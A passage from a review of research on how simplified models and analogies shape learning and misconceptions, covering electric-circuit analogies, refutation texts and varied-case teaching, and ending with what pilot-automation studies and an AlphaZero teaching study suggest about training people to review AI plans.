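The analysis left out 21 of the 36 students. It therefore covers only those who kept to one picture of current and, if that picture was water, knew how water behaves. People who switch between pictures may be more typical. The students reported their pictures after answering, so some may have chosen a description that suited their answers.

The statistical evidence is slightly weaker than Gentner and Gentner thought. They report an *F* value of 4.53, with 1 and 13 degrees of freedom, as significant at the 5 per cent level, but that value corresponds to a probability of about 5.3 per cent. The difference hardly matters in itself, though a result from 15 people needed some support from the second experiment.

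### The experiment with taught analogies

This time the researchers gave people an analogy. Eighteen students with little or no knowledge of electronics learned Ohm's law and read a one-page description of an analogy for current. Seven read about a crowd of mice running through gates to shouts of encouragement from a loudspeaker, six about water driven by a pump, and five about water from a reservoir. Everyone included had solved at least four of five simple calculations before going on to the four circuits.

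The crowd group did better on parallel resistors. On one task, 93 per cent of its answers said the current would be greater than or equal to the current with one resistor, compared with 63 per cent for the two water groups together. This measure counts "equal" as correct, although only "greater" is. On a second task, in which students marked the size of the current on a scale, 71 per cent of the crowd group (five of seven) correctly showed a greater current, compared with 50 per cent of the pump group (three of six) and 40 per cent of the reservoir group (two of five). The difference was not significant.

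Even the significant result is shaky, because the test appears to have treated each answer as coming from a different person. The percentages fit 13 of 14 answers compared with 14 of 22, with each person giving two answers.

Gentner and Gentner had also predicted that the reservoir group would do best on parallel batteries, but it did not. When the groups compared the voltage with that of a single battery, 40 per cent of the reservoir group's answers were right, compared with 64 per cent of the crowd group's and 33 per cent of the pump group's. On the scales, the figures were 20, 86 and 33 per cent respectively, and here the crowd group's lead was significant.

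This weakens the result for resistors too. The crowd group did better both on the problems where its model should have helped and on those where it should not have, so the crossover that made the first experiment persuasive is missing. Its members may have been more able, or the page about mice may have been easier to follow.

The researchers think this happened because the students did not understand water. When they asked the students about the rate of flow in the water and mouse systems, 32 to 42 per cent of the answers were correct, depending on the group. Guessing among the three options would give 33 per cent. People who do not know that two reservoirs side by side give the same pressure as one cannot use that fact to understand batteries.

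This defence is reasonable and fits the first experiment, where the researchers had screened the water users for this knowledge. But it does not explain the crowd group's success with batteries, since that group did no better than guessing on the flow of mice. A theory would also be impossible to refute if every failed prediction could be blamed on poor knowledge of the base. Researchers can avoid this by first measuring what people know about the base and then predicting their mistakes from that knowledge.

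Neither experiment tested whether a misleading analogy lasts. In the second, people answered questions soon after reading a single page. Gentner and Gentner suspect that some never adopted the model, because they already had their own ideas about electricity. The results are evidence about whether simple models influence reasoning, which Spiro and colleagues assume, but not about whether that influence survives correct teaching, which they also claim.

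A classroom discussion in *Learning physics in context* is slight evidence that wrong ideas about these circuits can last. A student who had just summarised Gentner and Gentner's paper for the class realised they had misunderstood combined batteries and said, "I think I was using the wrong model", but did not say where that model had come from.

### The belief that current gets used up

Whichever model they had read about, people commonly made the mistake of showing the current as different in different parts of a series circuit. On the scales, nobody in the crowd or pump groups showed it as the same throughout, and only 40 per cent of the reservoir group's answers did. Many people believe that a bulb or resistor uses up current, so that less returns to the battery than left it.

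Charge neither disappears nor piles up in a steady circuit. In the simple circuit above, 2 amperes enter the resistor and 2 amperes leave it. The circuit loses energy as heat, at a rate equal to the voltage times the current, which here is 12 watts.

*Talking Circuits* (Weatherby, 2025) reviews research on how children picture a battery and bulb. Some think one wire carries electricity to the bulb, which consumes it. The humanities students in the Montreal brain scans accepted circuits of this kind. Others think both wires carry electricity to the bulb, where the two currents meet. A third group thinks the current goes round the loop but comes back weaker. Researchers first described these ideas in New Zealand and later found them in Australia and several European countries. The idea of a weakened current becomes more common as children get older, and in British research the correct picture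 overtook it only among those who had chosen to study physics after sixteen.

Much of this comes from outside the classroom. *Auswirkungen von Analogiemodellen auf den Aufbau konzeptuellen Wissens im Sachunterricht der Grundschule* (Haider and Fölling-Albers, 2020), a study of German primary schools, compares the children's idea to a campfire using up wood. Everyday language encourages this idea. English speakers talk about power consumption, and the German word *Stromverbrauch* literally means "current consumption". Batteries do go flat, so the children are right that something runs down.

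The water analogy ought to correct this belief, since a water wheel does not use up water. But Gentner and Gentner found in later interviews that even college-educated people think the flow of water starts out strong, weakens along the pipe and drops sharply at a narrow point. The interviewees seemed to combine speed, pressure and rate of flow into a single "strength", and they did the same with electricity, using current, voltage, power and force almost interchangeably. Combining them is bound to mislead, because pressure falls along a pipe, as voltage does across a resistor, while the rate of flow stays the same.

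Taber's *Current only slows down at the resistor* describes a fourth-year secondary school pupil called Amy, who had learned the water analogy in class. She thought that water slowed down only in a narrow section, and that current likewise slowed down only at a resistor. Taber concludes that the analogy misled her because she misunderstood water.

That may be so, but Amy's ideas about electricity could also have shaped how she described the water. Taber points out that students commonly think a resistor has only a local effect, and Amy may already have believed this. The same doubt applies to Gentner and Gentner's interviews. People who made similar mistakes about water and electricity could have carried them over from one to the other, or made both because of a general feeling that effort gets used up along the way.

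Students rarely get a chance to correct their ideas about water. According to *Electric fluid to electric current*, few teachers who use the analogy build a working model of it. Even a real water circuit might not correct those ideas, because most of what matters, such as the water's pressure, is invisible.

Adults who work with electricity do not all picture it the same way either. In *Mental models of electricity* (1999), Borges and the science educator John Gilbert asked Brazilian students, teachers, engineers and people who handled electricity at work to predict the outcome of a series of demonstrations, watch them and explain the results. From the interviews, they identified four models of current, which could be stages in learning. Like Kaufman's study of the circulation, this one compared different people, so it cannot show that anyone moved from one model to the next.

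### Classroom comparisons

If students do not understand water pressure, a teacher could start from something they know better. The German physics educator Jan-Philipp Burde chose air, because most children have pumped up a tyre or let down an air mattress. His course describes the electrons in a wire as behaving like a gas. The battery keeps them at high "electric pressure" on one side and low pressure on the other, and the difference drives a current through a bulb. Students colour high-pressure wires red and low-pressure wires blue, and they learn about voltage before current.

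Burde tested the course with 790 students in 36 classes in Frankfurt. Weatherby puts its advantage over ordinary teaching at 0.70 to 0.78 standard deviations, depending on how the students in the two groups are matched. That is a large benefit for a school course. But the comparison classes had ordinary lessons, not a carefully designed course based on water. Burde's course also changed the order of topics and the way students drew circuits, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from using air.

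The electron gas is also a simplification, and it falsely suggests that the density of electrons in a wire varies substantially. In a real wire the density hardly varies, and only tiny differences in surface charge drive the current. Students can read this in Weatherby's version of the textbook, but no lesson requires them to learn it.

Weatherby adapted the course for twelve- and thirteen-year-olds at an English school. All 228 students in the main analysis were taught using the idea of electric pressure, and about half also used a tablet app that prompted them to discuss problems in pairs. Average scores rose from 2.78 to 5.16 out of 27 without the app, and from 3.30 to 4.84 with it. The difference between these gains was not significant and accounted for 0.6 per cent of the variation in scores.

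Since all the students had the same analogy, the trial cannot show whether air works better than water. Its results do show that a short course may do little to change the belief that current gets used up. Before the lessons, students in the app group, who took both tests on computers, gave answers that fitted this belief in 27 per cent of the places where the test could detect it. Afterwards, they did so in 22 per cent. However, the test was too hard for these students and did not measure individual misconceptions very reliably.

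Haider and Fölling-Albers made a more direct comparison, with 254 third-graders aged about eight on average. One group learned about circuits from two water bottles at different levels, joined by tubes to a water wheel. Another used a crank that turned a propeller through a rubber belt, and a third had no analogy. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to the groups. The same specially trained teacher taught all of them, which removes one common weakness of classroom studies. The children's average scores, out of 2, on questions about whether current gets used up were as follows.

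| Lessons | Before | Just after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| Belt | 0.97 | 1.87 | 1.64 |
| No analogy | 0.96 | 1.78 | 1.53 |

Right after the lessons, children who had used either model did no better than those who had used none. Six months later, the belt group was ahead of the water group by a little under 0.4 standard deviations. The water group had lost more than half of its gain, and the belt group had lost about a quarter of its gain.

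Children can see that a belt does not get used up, but people often talk about using water. The bottles may also have misled them, because the wheel stops when the water levels become equal, which could look like a supply running out. Either explanation would mean that the choice of analogy affects what children remember. But each group contained only about four classes, so one unusual class could account for much of the difference. The water group also scored only 0.13 below the children who were given no analogy, which could easily be due to chance. The study gives some reason to prefer belts to bottles, but it does not establish that the bottles did harm.

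Leibfarth, Trautwein and colleagues (2025), in *Interviewstudie zu Modellen einfacher Stromkreise*, looked more closely at the mistakes that go with each model. They interviewed 14 German pupils aged twelve and thirteen who had not yet studied circuits in physics. Half learned the electron gas model, and the rest learned a waterfall model, in which a screw lifts water, which then runs down over a wheel.

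Nearly all the waterfall pupils understood that the wheel does not change the amount of water flowing, because the same water keeps going round. Most of the electron-gas pupils had trouble with the equivalent question, and many said the current was greater before the bulb than after it. Leibfarth and colleagues think these pupils may have been confusing current with electric pressure, which does differ between the two sides.

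The waterfall pupils had more difficulty with parallel circuits. Several assumed that a fixed flow of water divides between two wheels. In the circuit with two 3-ohm resistors in parallel, the original 2 amperes would then split into 1 ampere through each resistor, but each actually carries 2. The pupils also found it harder to apply what they knew about the model to an electric circuit, perhaps because a waterfall looks less like a circuit.

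Each group had only seven pupils, so these patterns are merely suggestive, but they are the kind Gentner and Gentner were looking for. Each model made some questions easier and others harder. Burde, Weatherby and Kronenberger (2021) conclude in *An analogical simulation for teaching electric circuits* that no single analogy is ideal for every important aspect of a simple circuit.

### Where the errors come from

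These studies make it likely that analogies affect how people reason about circuits, but they provide much less evidence that the water analogy makes reasoning worse. A beginner who follows the rule that more drag means less flow will get parallel resistors wrong without thinking of water. Gentner and Gentner had no group that learned Ohm's law without an analogy, so the crowd analogy may have helped the people who used it while the water analogy had no effect.

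The idea that a fixed flow divides between two wheels is the error most likely to have come from the analogy, since a river does keep arriving at much the same rate whatever people build downstream. But Leibfarth and colleagues note that learners often think a battery supplies a fixed current, and researchers have found this belief in many students who never learned about the waterfall. The analogy may have strengthened a mistake the pupils were already inclined to make.

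Poor knowledge of water probably matters more. People who used the water analogy did well on battery problems in the experiment that screened them for knowledge of water tanks, and badly in the one that did not. The comparison is imperfect because the first group had chosen the analogy for themselves. Still, a teacher can easily check students' knowledge of water by asking, before mentioning batteries, what a second tank beside the first would do to the flow.

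The water analogy is least responsible for the belief that current gets used up. The German third-graders already held this belief to some extent before their lessons, and six months afterwards all three groups were drifting back towards it, including the children who had never seen a model. Their scores on whether current flows in a loop had hardly fallen, from about 1.8 to about 1.75, so they had not simply forgotten the lessons. This looks more like an everyday idea surviving alongside the correct one than a teacher's simplification becoming entrenched. But it is harder to understand that a bulb converts energy without using up current than to remember that current flows in a loop, and children may forget the harder idea sooner.

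## Whether later teaching can undo an early simplification

The German third-graders had good lessons on circuits, but six months later they were drifting back towards the idea that bulbs use up current. To make a correction last longer, a teacher could warn students where a simple model fails, ask them to reflect on their answers, refute the misconception outright, add analogies that correct the original analogy, or take students through many varied cases.

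If early simplifications become entrenched, a short correction should have little effect. If simple models are useful first steps, ordinary good teaching should be almost enough to correct them. If first ideas remain alongside correct ones, a correction should work at first but later wear off partly, or fail when people are hurried.

### Warnings and reflection

Spiro and colleagues relied on interviews for their claim that warnings fade. Controlled trials that test the effect of telling students where an analogy breaks down are hard to find.

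There is better evidence about reflection. In guided reflection, a doctor writes down the first diagnosis that comes to mind, lists the findings for and against it, does the same for some alternatives, and then chooses. Five earlier studies had found that this helped, but *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) found no effect on accuracy among 186 Irish medical students in their fourth and fifth years.

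Each student diagnosed four written cases based on real patients, including cases of appendicitis and colon cancer. A control group gave only a first impression. The researchers asked the other students to work through the reflection procedure and give either two or six alternative diagnoses. The control group got 47 per cent of the cases right, compared with 42 per cent for students asked for two alternatives and 41 per cent for those asked for six, but these differences were not significant. Students who reflected changed 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 40 right diagnoses to wrong ones, an imbalance that could easily be due to chance.

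The students who reflected included the correct diagnosis among their guesses in about 70 per cent of cases. Being allowed several guesses made this easier, but in more than a quarter of cases they thought of the correct diagnosis and then chose another.

Lambe and colleagues suggest that students may already reason slowly and analytically, in which case the control group's "first impressions" were not really quick. They also point out that none of their patients had a second illness, and that earlier research found reflection most useful in complex cases. Reflection might therefore still help experienced doctors with such cases.

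No participant in this trial was known to hold a misconception from a simplified lesson, so the trial bears only indirectly on the three views. Its result counts slightly against the third view, that people go wrong mainly because a first idea comes to mind before a better one. If that were so, time to think and an instruction to look for contrary evidence should have helped, and they did not. Reflection is even less promising for correcting a false belief, because a student who thinks that hearts fail by overstretching will find apparent support for that belief in a patient with an enlarged heart.

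### Refutation text

A refutation text states a misconception, says it is wrong and gives the correct account. One on heart failure might read: "Many people think the heart fails because its fibres stretch too far. This is wrong. The muscle weakens first, for chemical reasons, and the heart enlarges afterwards." An ordinary text would contain only the last sentence.

In *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) describe a leading explanation, from the psychologists Kendeou and O'Brien, of why this might work. Reading the misconception brings it back to mind. The correct account follows at once, so the reader has both in working memory and can notice that they conflict. The two ideas then compete, and a good explanation makes the correct one more likely to come to mind next time. An ordinary text may never bring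 the old idea to mind, so the reader can learn the new fact and keep the misconception, as many students did with the two loops of the circulation.

This explanation assumes that information stored in long-term memory stays there. Refutation would then give the correct idea an advantage without removing the old one, much as in the coexistence view.

Danielson and colleagues combined the results of 71 articles, with 10,265 participants. People who read a refutation text scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on accurate beliefs than people who read another kind of text, which means the typical refutation reader did better than about 64 per cent of the comparison group. Refutation also reduced inaccurate beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations. They found little sign that journals had inflated these averages by publishing only successful results.

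The effect of refutation varies widely around the average. According to Danielson and colleagues, the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.53 and 1.26. If effects follow a normal distribution, that range implies that refutation does worse than the alternative in roughly one comparison in five. The researchers examined 26 features, including the subject, the style of the text and the type of question, but none explained the variation. A teacher can therefore expect refutation to help on average but cannot tell beforehand whether it will help with a particular topic. In one of the two main analyses, the benefit was clear for college students but not statistically significant for schoolchildren.

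Another recent dispute concerns corrections of scientific misinformation among the public. Chan and Albarracín's analysis of 75 studies found an average benefit of 0.11 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) rejects that conclusion. Either way, the result may not apply to medical students, because people may have political or personal reasons for believing misinformation, and few students have such reasons for holding the overstretched-heart misconception.

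### How long a refutation lasts

Mason and Geller (2025), in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, tested 95 undergraduates before reading, straight afterwards and two weeks later. The students first judged six common scientific misconceptions true or false, then read refutations of three and ordinary explanations of the other three. The two versions of each text were nearly identical, but the ordinary one left out the statement that people commonly hold a different, mistaken belief. The percentages who accepted the misconceptions were as follows:

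| Text | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 61 | 21 | 29 |
| Ordinary explanation | 66 | 40 | 45 |

The refutation's advantage shrank only from 19 percentage points to 16. This is also the closest thing to a controlled test of a warning, since one short statement produced the advantage. It suggests that warnings can work when a full explanation comes with them, but it does not show that a warning would work alone or that its effect would last for years.

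The ordinary explanation also reduced belief in the misconceptions by about two-fifths, and most of that improvement remained two weeks later. This is better than the entrenchment view would suggest, since on that view correct teaching usually leaves misconceptions untouched.

But Spiro and colleagues were interested in sets of beliefs that support one another, whereas Mason and Geller tested separate statements. Someone can learn that a statement is false without changing much else they believe. Danielson and colleagues similarly write that a single text can correct a particular claim, but that many researchers think more deeply rooted ideas need longer and more interactive teaching.

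Belief in the refuted misconceptions also rose again, from 21 to 29 per cent. The first idea may have survived, or readers may have forgotten the text and had to guess or work out the answer afresh. Mason and Geller cite other studies in which the benefit of refutation lasted, and some in which belief returned to its original level. In the meta-analysis, the delay before the test did not predict the size of the benefit.

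People seem more likely to reject a misconception when the correct account surprises them. Among people who had accepted a misconception, the odds of rejecting it straight after reading nearly tripled with each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise. Two weeks later, the odds still nearly doubled with each point. Readers of refutations were more surprised, which accounted for part of the refutations' advantage. Surprise may make people pay attention to the correct account, or it may just be a sign that they noticed the conflict with what they believed, which Spiro and colleagues say students often fail to do.

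There is much less evidence on transfer, which matters most to someone who has to judge new cases. Mason and Geller's students saw the same statements at every test. Danielson and colleagues classified tests by whether the questions were open or closed, but not by whether readers had to apply the correction to something new. The benefit was 0.39 standard deviations on open questions and 0.45 on closed ones, which was not a significant difference. So readers can do more than choose the right answer from a list, but explaining a corrected idea is still easier than recognising when a patient's condition depends on it.

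According to Danielson and colleagues, refuting a misconception rarely teaches it to people who had never heard of it, and the effect is small when it occurs. A teacher could therefore refute the likely misconception in the same lesson as the simple model, before students get used to it.

### Adding analogies to correct the first

Spiro and colleagues thought students would forget a warning about an analogy's faults but might remember a second analogy as vivid as the first. Their main example is a series of analogies for muscle that begins with a rowing crew, whose oars stand for the cross-bridges. Each later analogy is meant to correct a fault in the earlier ones.

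| Analogy | What it gets right | What it still gets wrong or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A rowing crew | Many small arms move back and forth against a resistance | The arms seem to pull in unison and able to tangle. The pull is not towards the middle, and nothing changes width. |
| Two crews facing each other in one boat | The pull is towards the middle | Oars slip through water, but cross-bridges grip the actin and move it |
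| A turnbuckle | The ends come together although no part changes length, and there is a limit to shortening | There are no separate arms, and little to suggest a limit to stretching |
| Finger cuffs | The covering gets thinner as it stretches, up to a length at which it would break | Everything inside the covering |
| A galley ship | An officer calls out which rowers are to pull, so the number pulling can vary | How the signal reaches the arms, and how they get their energy |

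A turnbuckle is a device for tightening wires, made of a metal sleeve with a threaded rod screwed into each end. Turning the sleeve draws the rods inward, much as the actin filaments slide inward in a muscle. Finger cuffs are a toy woven tube that narrows and grips your fingers when you try to pull them out. The tube represents the mesh of collagen and elastin around the muscle fibres.

The last two analogies are the most relevant to heart failure. Finger cuffs give students reason to doubt that the fibres could stretch far enough to lose their grip. The galley ship introduces activation, the part of the correct explanation that students knew about but seldom used. A ship can slow down because few rowers are pulling, even if every oar works perfectly. A teacher can explain where the rowers' energy comes from by zooming in on a single rower, who has to eat. Spiro and colleagues also suggest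 replacing the students' own picture of a failing heart, a saggy balloon, with a dying car battery.

Students could easily get lost among so many pictures, so the researchers propose a composite image in which some pictures are vivid and others fade into the background, depending on the question. For a question about a very long fibre, a student would imagine finger cuffs with two crews rowing inside them. The two crews replace the single crew altogether because they keep everything useful in it. A teacher can stress the change by colouring one crew red and the other blue. The turnbuckle cannot replace the crews in the same way because it has nothing that corresponds to the rowers' arms.

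Teaching muscle with five analogies is ingenious, but by 1988 the researchers had not completed any formal tests of the method. They had used it informally, thought this had gone well, and invited readers to consider how much they had learned from the drawings. Their own theory also gives a reason to doubt the method. If students keep the core of an analogy and forget its limits, they may do this with all five. The galley ship, for example, wrongly suggests that something selects particular cross-bridges. Calcium makes more places available for them to attach, and chance largely decides which ones do. Students also need to understand quite a lot about muscle already to know which picture suits which question.

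*Promoting fourth graders' conceptual change of their understanding of electric current* (2005) reports a small experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 32 children to learn about series and parallel circuits with no analogy, a single analogy, several similar analogies or several complementary ones. They concluded that analogies deepened the children's understanding and helped them overcome misconceptions.

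That conclusion favours the view that simple models are useful steps. It contrasts with the German study, in which children who learned from a model did no better at first than those who had none. But the comparison most relevant to Spiro and colleagues is between complementary analogies and a single one. The 32 children were split into four groups of about eight, so two groups would have to differ by about one and a half standard deviations for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and few teaching methods have such a large effect.

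The researchers traced the children's difficulties to an assumption about what kind of thing electric current is. Extra analogies can correct one another only where they differ, so they may not correct an assumption they share. If children think of current as a substance, for example, a teacher who adds a crowd to the water analogy may correct their ideas about parallel resistors but not this assumption, since water and crowds are both made of stuff that moves.

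### Returning to varied cases

Spiro and colleagues propose a broader remedy in their cognitive flexibility theory. They want students to learn concepts through cases and return to each case several times from different points of view. They compare this to crossing a landscape in many directions, an image from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A student who reads about a patient only in a chapter on narrowed blood vessels will tend to remember that patient as an example of narrowed vessels. If the patient reappears alongside others whose problem is blood volume, the student may see that both vessel narrowing and blood volume matter.

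The researchers built computer programs to teach in this way. One divided the film *Citizen Kane* into short scenes and labelled them using ten themes, such as the corrupting effect of wealth. A student could ask for every scene that involved one theme, or two together, and the program would play those scenes with a commentary on how the theme applied in each. The same scene came up repeatedly alongside different ones. The researchers made similar programs about military strategy and the heart and circulation.

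These programs introduce complexity from the beginning, but in small pieces. A short scene may involve several themes at once without overwhelming anyone. This partly answers cognitive load theory, according to which teachers should also present less at a time. Spiro and colleagues present less by shortening the case while keeping its parts together, whereas the accounting lessons separated the parts.

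The researchers first tested the approach with printed texts about the twentieth century, which high school students read on three occasions. One group read a conventional text that put each example under one of three general headings, and read it the same way every time. The other group read the examples in pairs, with a commentary linking them, and the pairs changed at each reading. To measure transfer, the researchers tested how well students remembered the gist of new quotations about the century.

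In the better-known test, which used a computer, Jacobson and Spiro (*Hypertext learning environments, cognitive flexibility, and the transfer of complex knowledge*, 1993) randomly assigned 34 people to two ways of studying the social effects of technology. Both groups began with the same six cases, including a French attempt to develop an electric car and research on an artificial heart. One group then practised facts and themes in a multiple-choice drill, while the other reread parts of the cases grouped by 15 different combinations of themes. Everyone took short-answer tests and wrote essays about new situations.

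| Test | Conventional text or drill | Varied cases |
|---|---|---|
| Twentieth century: improvement in memory | 83.4% | 41.9% |
| Twentieth century: improvement in transfer | 28% | 129% |
| Technology: score for facts | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| Technology: essay score after two sessions | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Technology: essay score after four sessions | 7.2 | 9.5 |

In both experiments the conventional group remembered more, but the varied group did better with new material. This crossover is persuasive, like the one in Gentner and Gentner's first experiment, because a more able or more motivated group would probably have done better on everything. The varied group's advantage in essays was significant only after the fourth session. A school that tested only facts, or tested too early, would conclude that the conventional method was better.

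The size of the benefit is much less certain. The improvements in the first experiment are percentages of the students' original scores, so 129 per cent could be a small gain from a low score. Remembering the gist of an unfamiliar quotation is also very different from deciding what to do about a patient. Spiro and colleagues say that several similar experiments showed the same pattern but that the differences were "often small". They expect longer courses to produce larger differences, which is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

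Jacobson and Spiro also compared their approach with a weak alternative. They designed the drill to be rigid and to present knowledge out of context, and few good teachers would prepare students for essays that way. A stronger comparison would give the other group ordinary discussion of the same cases, or practice essays with feedback. In *Cognitive Flexibility Hypertext and the Role of the Learning Task*, Harvey, Jonassen and Clariana later used the approach to teach about sexual harassment and measured transfer. But they studied how the learners' task affected the results, not whether the approach works better than another.

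Neither of the two main experiments began with people who had learned a simplification and were known to hold a misconception. The results support using varied cases to help people apply knowledge they already have but fail to use, known as inert knowledge. They do not show that varied cases remove false beliefs, and they are compatible with all three views of simple models. Someone who thinks that first ideas survive could say that varied practice teaches people when to use each idea. Smith and colleagues could say that it teaches people the limits of a useful rule.

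Varied cases also take more time to prepare and study than a page of refutation. Feltovich and colleagues accept that a curriculum cannot treat every concept this thoroughly, and recommend saving the effort for the most important and difficult ones. For a single false belief, refutation is the obvious first choice because it is quicker and has far more evidence behind it.

### An experiment to separate the three views

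None of these studies both controlled how people first learned a subject and then tried to correct any resulting misconceptions. An experiment that did both would randomly assign learners to start with either a simple model or the full one. Everyone would later take the same full course and receive the same refutation of the simple model's likely errors. Several months afterwards, they would judge new cases.

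The design needs a third group that starts with an unrelated subject. Without it, the only comparison would be with learners who began with the full model, and they might do better merely because they studied it twice. The third group provides the crucial comparison for entrenchment. If an early simplification does lasting harm, learners who began with the simple model should do worse than this group, despite having had an extra lesson on the topic.

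An invented machine would again make a good subject. It would need several interacting parts, combined differently from case to case, or supporters of Spiro and colleagues could object that the domain was well structured. They could also object if the simple lesson lasted only an hour, so learners should work with the simple model for several weeks and take a test on which they can get good marks by using it, as medical students do with introductory biology.

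The final test should include some cases where the simple model gives the wrong answer and some where it gives the right one. Researchers would count the errors that the simple model predicts separately from other mistakes. Learners would answer some cases with a time limit and others without one, then answer direct questions about the parts that the simple model left out. The researchers would also test people just before the refutation to check that there was a misconception to correct. They should test only a random half of each group at this point, because the questions might bring the old idea to mind and make the refutation work better.

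Suppose that, months later, 30 per cent of those who began with the simple model make its characteristic error, compared with 15 per cent of those who began with nothing. Researchers would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If the difference appeared even without a time limit, the simplification would have become entrenched despite a good correction. If it appeared only under a time limit, people would have kept the first idea alongside the correct one. If those who began with the simple model did at least as well as both other groups, with or without a time limit, the model would have been a useful first step.

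## What the findings predict for people trained to review AI plans

Since the 1980s, airline pilots have supervised a machine that carries out plans. An airliner's flight management system is a computer that steers the aircraft along a route the pilots type in, and it can climb, level off and descend without further instructions. The pilots watch what the aircraft does and step in if something goes wrong. Their training covers only part of what the system can do, so they are fairly similar to overseers who have learned a simplified plan model.

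### Pilots and flight computers

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, began their study of Boeing 737-300 pilots with a survey. Of the 887 pilots they approached at one airline, 135 replied, and 45 per cent of these agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 67 per cent disagreed, compared with 28 per cent of the others. Experience may have filled the gaps in their knowledge, or it may only have made them more confident.

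The pilots also described times when the system surprised them. One crew had entered a planned cruising height of 31,000 feet, but air traffic controllers told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the entry. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun its descent, and slowed from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which caused an alert at air traffic control. Neither the original entry nor levelling off at 29,000 feet was a mistake in itself, but the combination produced a bad descent.

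Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. The course taught "recipes" for standard tasks, which the crews learned quickly. Even late in the course, many pilots had trouble with unusual situations because they did not understand how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might be able to describe what the automatic throttles do in a normal take-off but struggle to work out what they would do in an abandoned one.

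The most informative results come from a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco that the researchers filled with tasks likely to expose such gaps. Fourteen of the 20 pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and the other six had nearly finished their training. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. But when the researchers asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 would have pulled the throttles back and braked without disconnecting the automatic throttles. At that speed, the automatic throttles would have pushed the levers forward again to take-off power.

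According to Sarter and Woods, 13 of the pilots did not understand how the automatic throttles work during take-off. Another three had this knowledge but did not apply it, so their knowledge was inert. Only four gave the right answer, and one of them did not know why it was right.

Few of these errors were clearly misconceptions. The best candidate came from a question about how to cancel an automatic approach to the runway once the aircraft had locked on to the landing signals. Six pilots thought pressing the approach button again would cancel it. A second press switches off many household devices, but it would not have worked here.

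The simulator study is therefore better evidence that short training leaves gaps in knowledge than that it creates false beliefs. It also had no comparison group of pilots who had learned a fuller model, and the displays may have contributed to the pilots' errors as much as the training did. For example, when the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed, its indicator simply disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking straight at the display.

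A later survey suggests that experience does not reliably fill the gaps. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain surprising events in which the automation had worked as its designers intended. They analysed 178 questionnaires, each covering three of five events.

| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable | Pilots with no acceptable explanation |
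|---|---|---|
| Overshot the turn onto the landing path | 83% | 9% |
| Failed to level off after a late change of height | 49% | 42% |
| Failed to turn straight after take-off | 48% | 32% |
| Did not follow the path to a new runway | 29% | 58% |
| Missed height restrictions during descent | 21% | 61% |

Pilots with more flying hours did no better, although the captains reported an average of more than 9,000 hours in automated aircraft. Fewer than 5 per cent of the pilots said they knew only a little about automation.

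Mauro and colleagues conclude that understanding falls as the automation gets more complex. The table also fits a slightly different explanation, that pilots understand an event better when it resembles something that happens when flying by hand. A person flying by hand would also overshoot the landing path if they approached it too fast and at too sharp an angle, so pilots could explain that event from their own experience. The two hardest events depended on how the computer stores and uses data, which has no equivalent in flying by hand. If this explanation is right, an overseer who judges an AI system's plan by imagining how a competent colleague would do the job might do well until the system works in a way no colleague would. Five events are too few to separate the two explanations.

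Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn, for each mode, what it controls, which data it uses, what it is meant to achieve, and what happens when it succeeds or fails. They do not recommend teaching all the engineering, so this is still a simplified model, and Smith or Clement would presumably approve of it. A similar model for overseers might work much better than a list of typical steps, but Mauro and colleagues did not test their proposal.

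An organisation may also find it hard to pay for training that goes beyond recipes. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), Woods and Sarter report that airline training managers said they had to rely on recipes more than anyone liked. Airlines were under pressure to shorten their courses, partly because people expected automation to reduce the need for training. An organisation that introduces AI to save staff time will probably face the same pressure.

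### When the designers simplify too

The people who decide what goes into a simplified plan model may oversimplify too. Feltovich, Hoffman and colleagues (2004) argue in *Keeping it too simple* that designers of complex systems face the same difficulties as the systems' future users. Designers also have a "reductive tendency" and might assume, for instance, that a principle that worked in one workplace will have the same effects in another. When evidence shows that their understanding is too simple, they are likely to protect it with knowledge shields, as the cardiologists did with their diagnoses.

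The authors offer this argument as an assumption about designers, not an experimental result. Woods and Sarter provide some informal support. When they told designers about breakdowns between pilots and automation, the designers replied that the system had performed as intended, that the pilots had behaved erratically, or that some people were too set in their ways to use modern technology. But these are the researchers' paraphrases, and some of the designers' other replies, about costs and regulations, described real constraints.

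If the argument is right, the problem could be worse for AI plans than for medicine. The medical students' teachers had access to a fuller account of the heart, even if some taught an outdated one. The developers of an AI system may not fully understand why it chooses one plan over another. They could unknowingly leave something important out of the reviewers' training, and later lessons would not correct the omission until somebody discovered it.

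### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched it for ideas that human players did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

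The researchers represented each idea as a direction in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network. They kept only ideas that contained something absent from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples. For each idea they kept, they chose chess positions in which it strongly influenced AlphaZero's play.

Each grandmaster first chose moves in 12 or 16 of these positions. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and part of its calculations. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that involved the same ideas. The researchers counted a move as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

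| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
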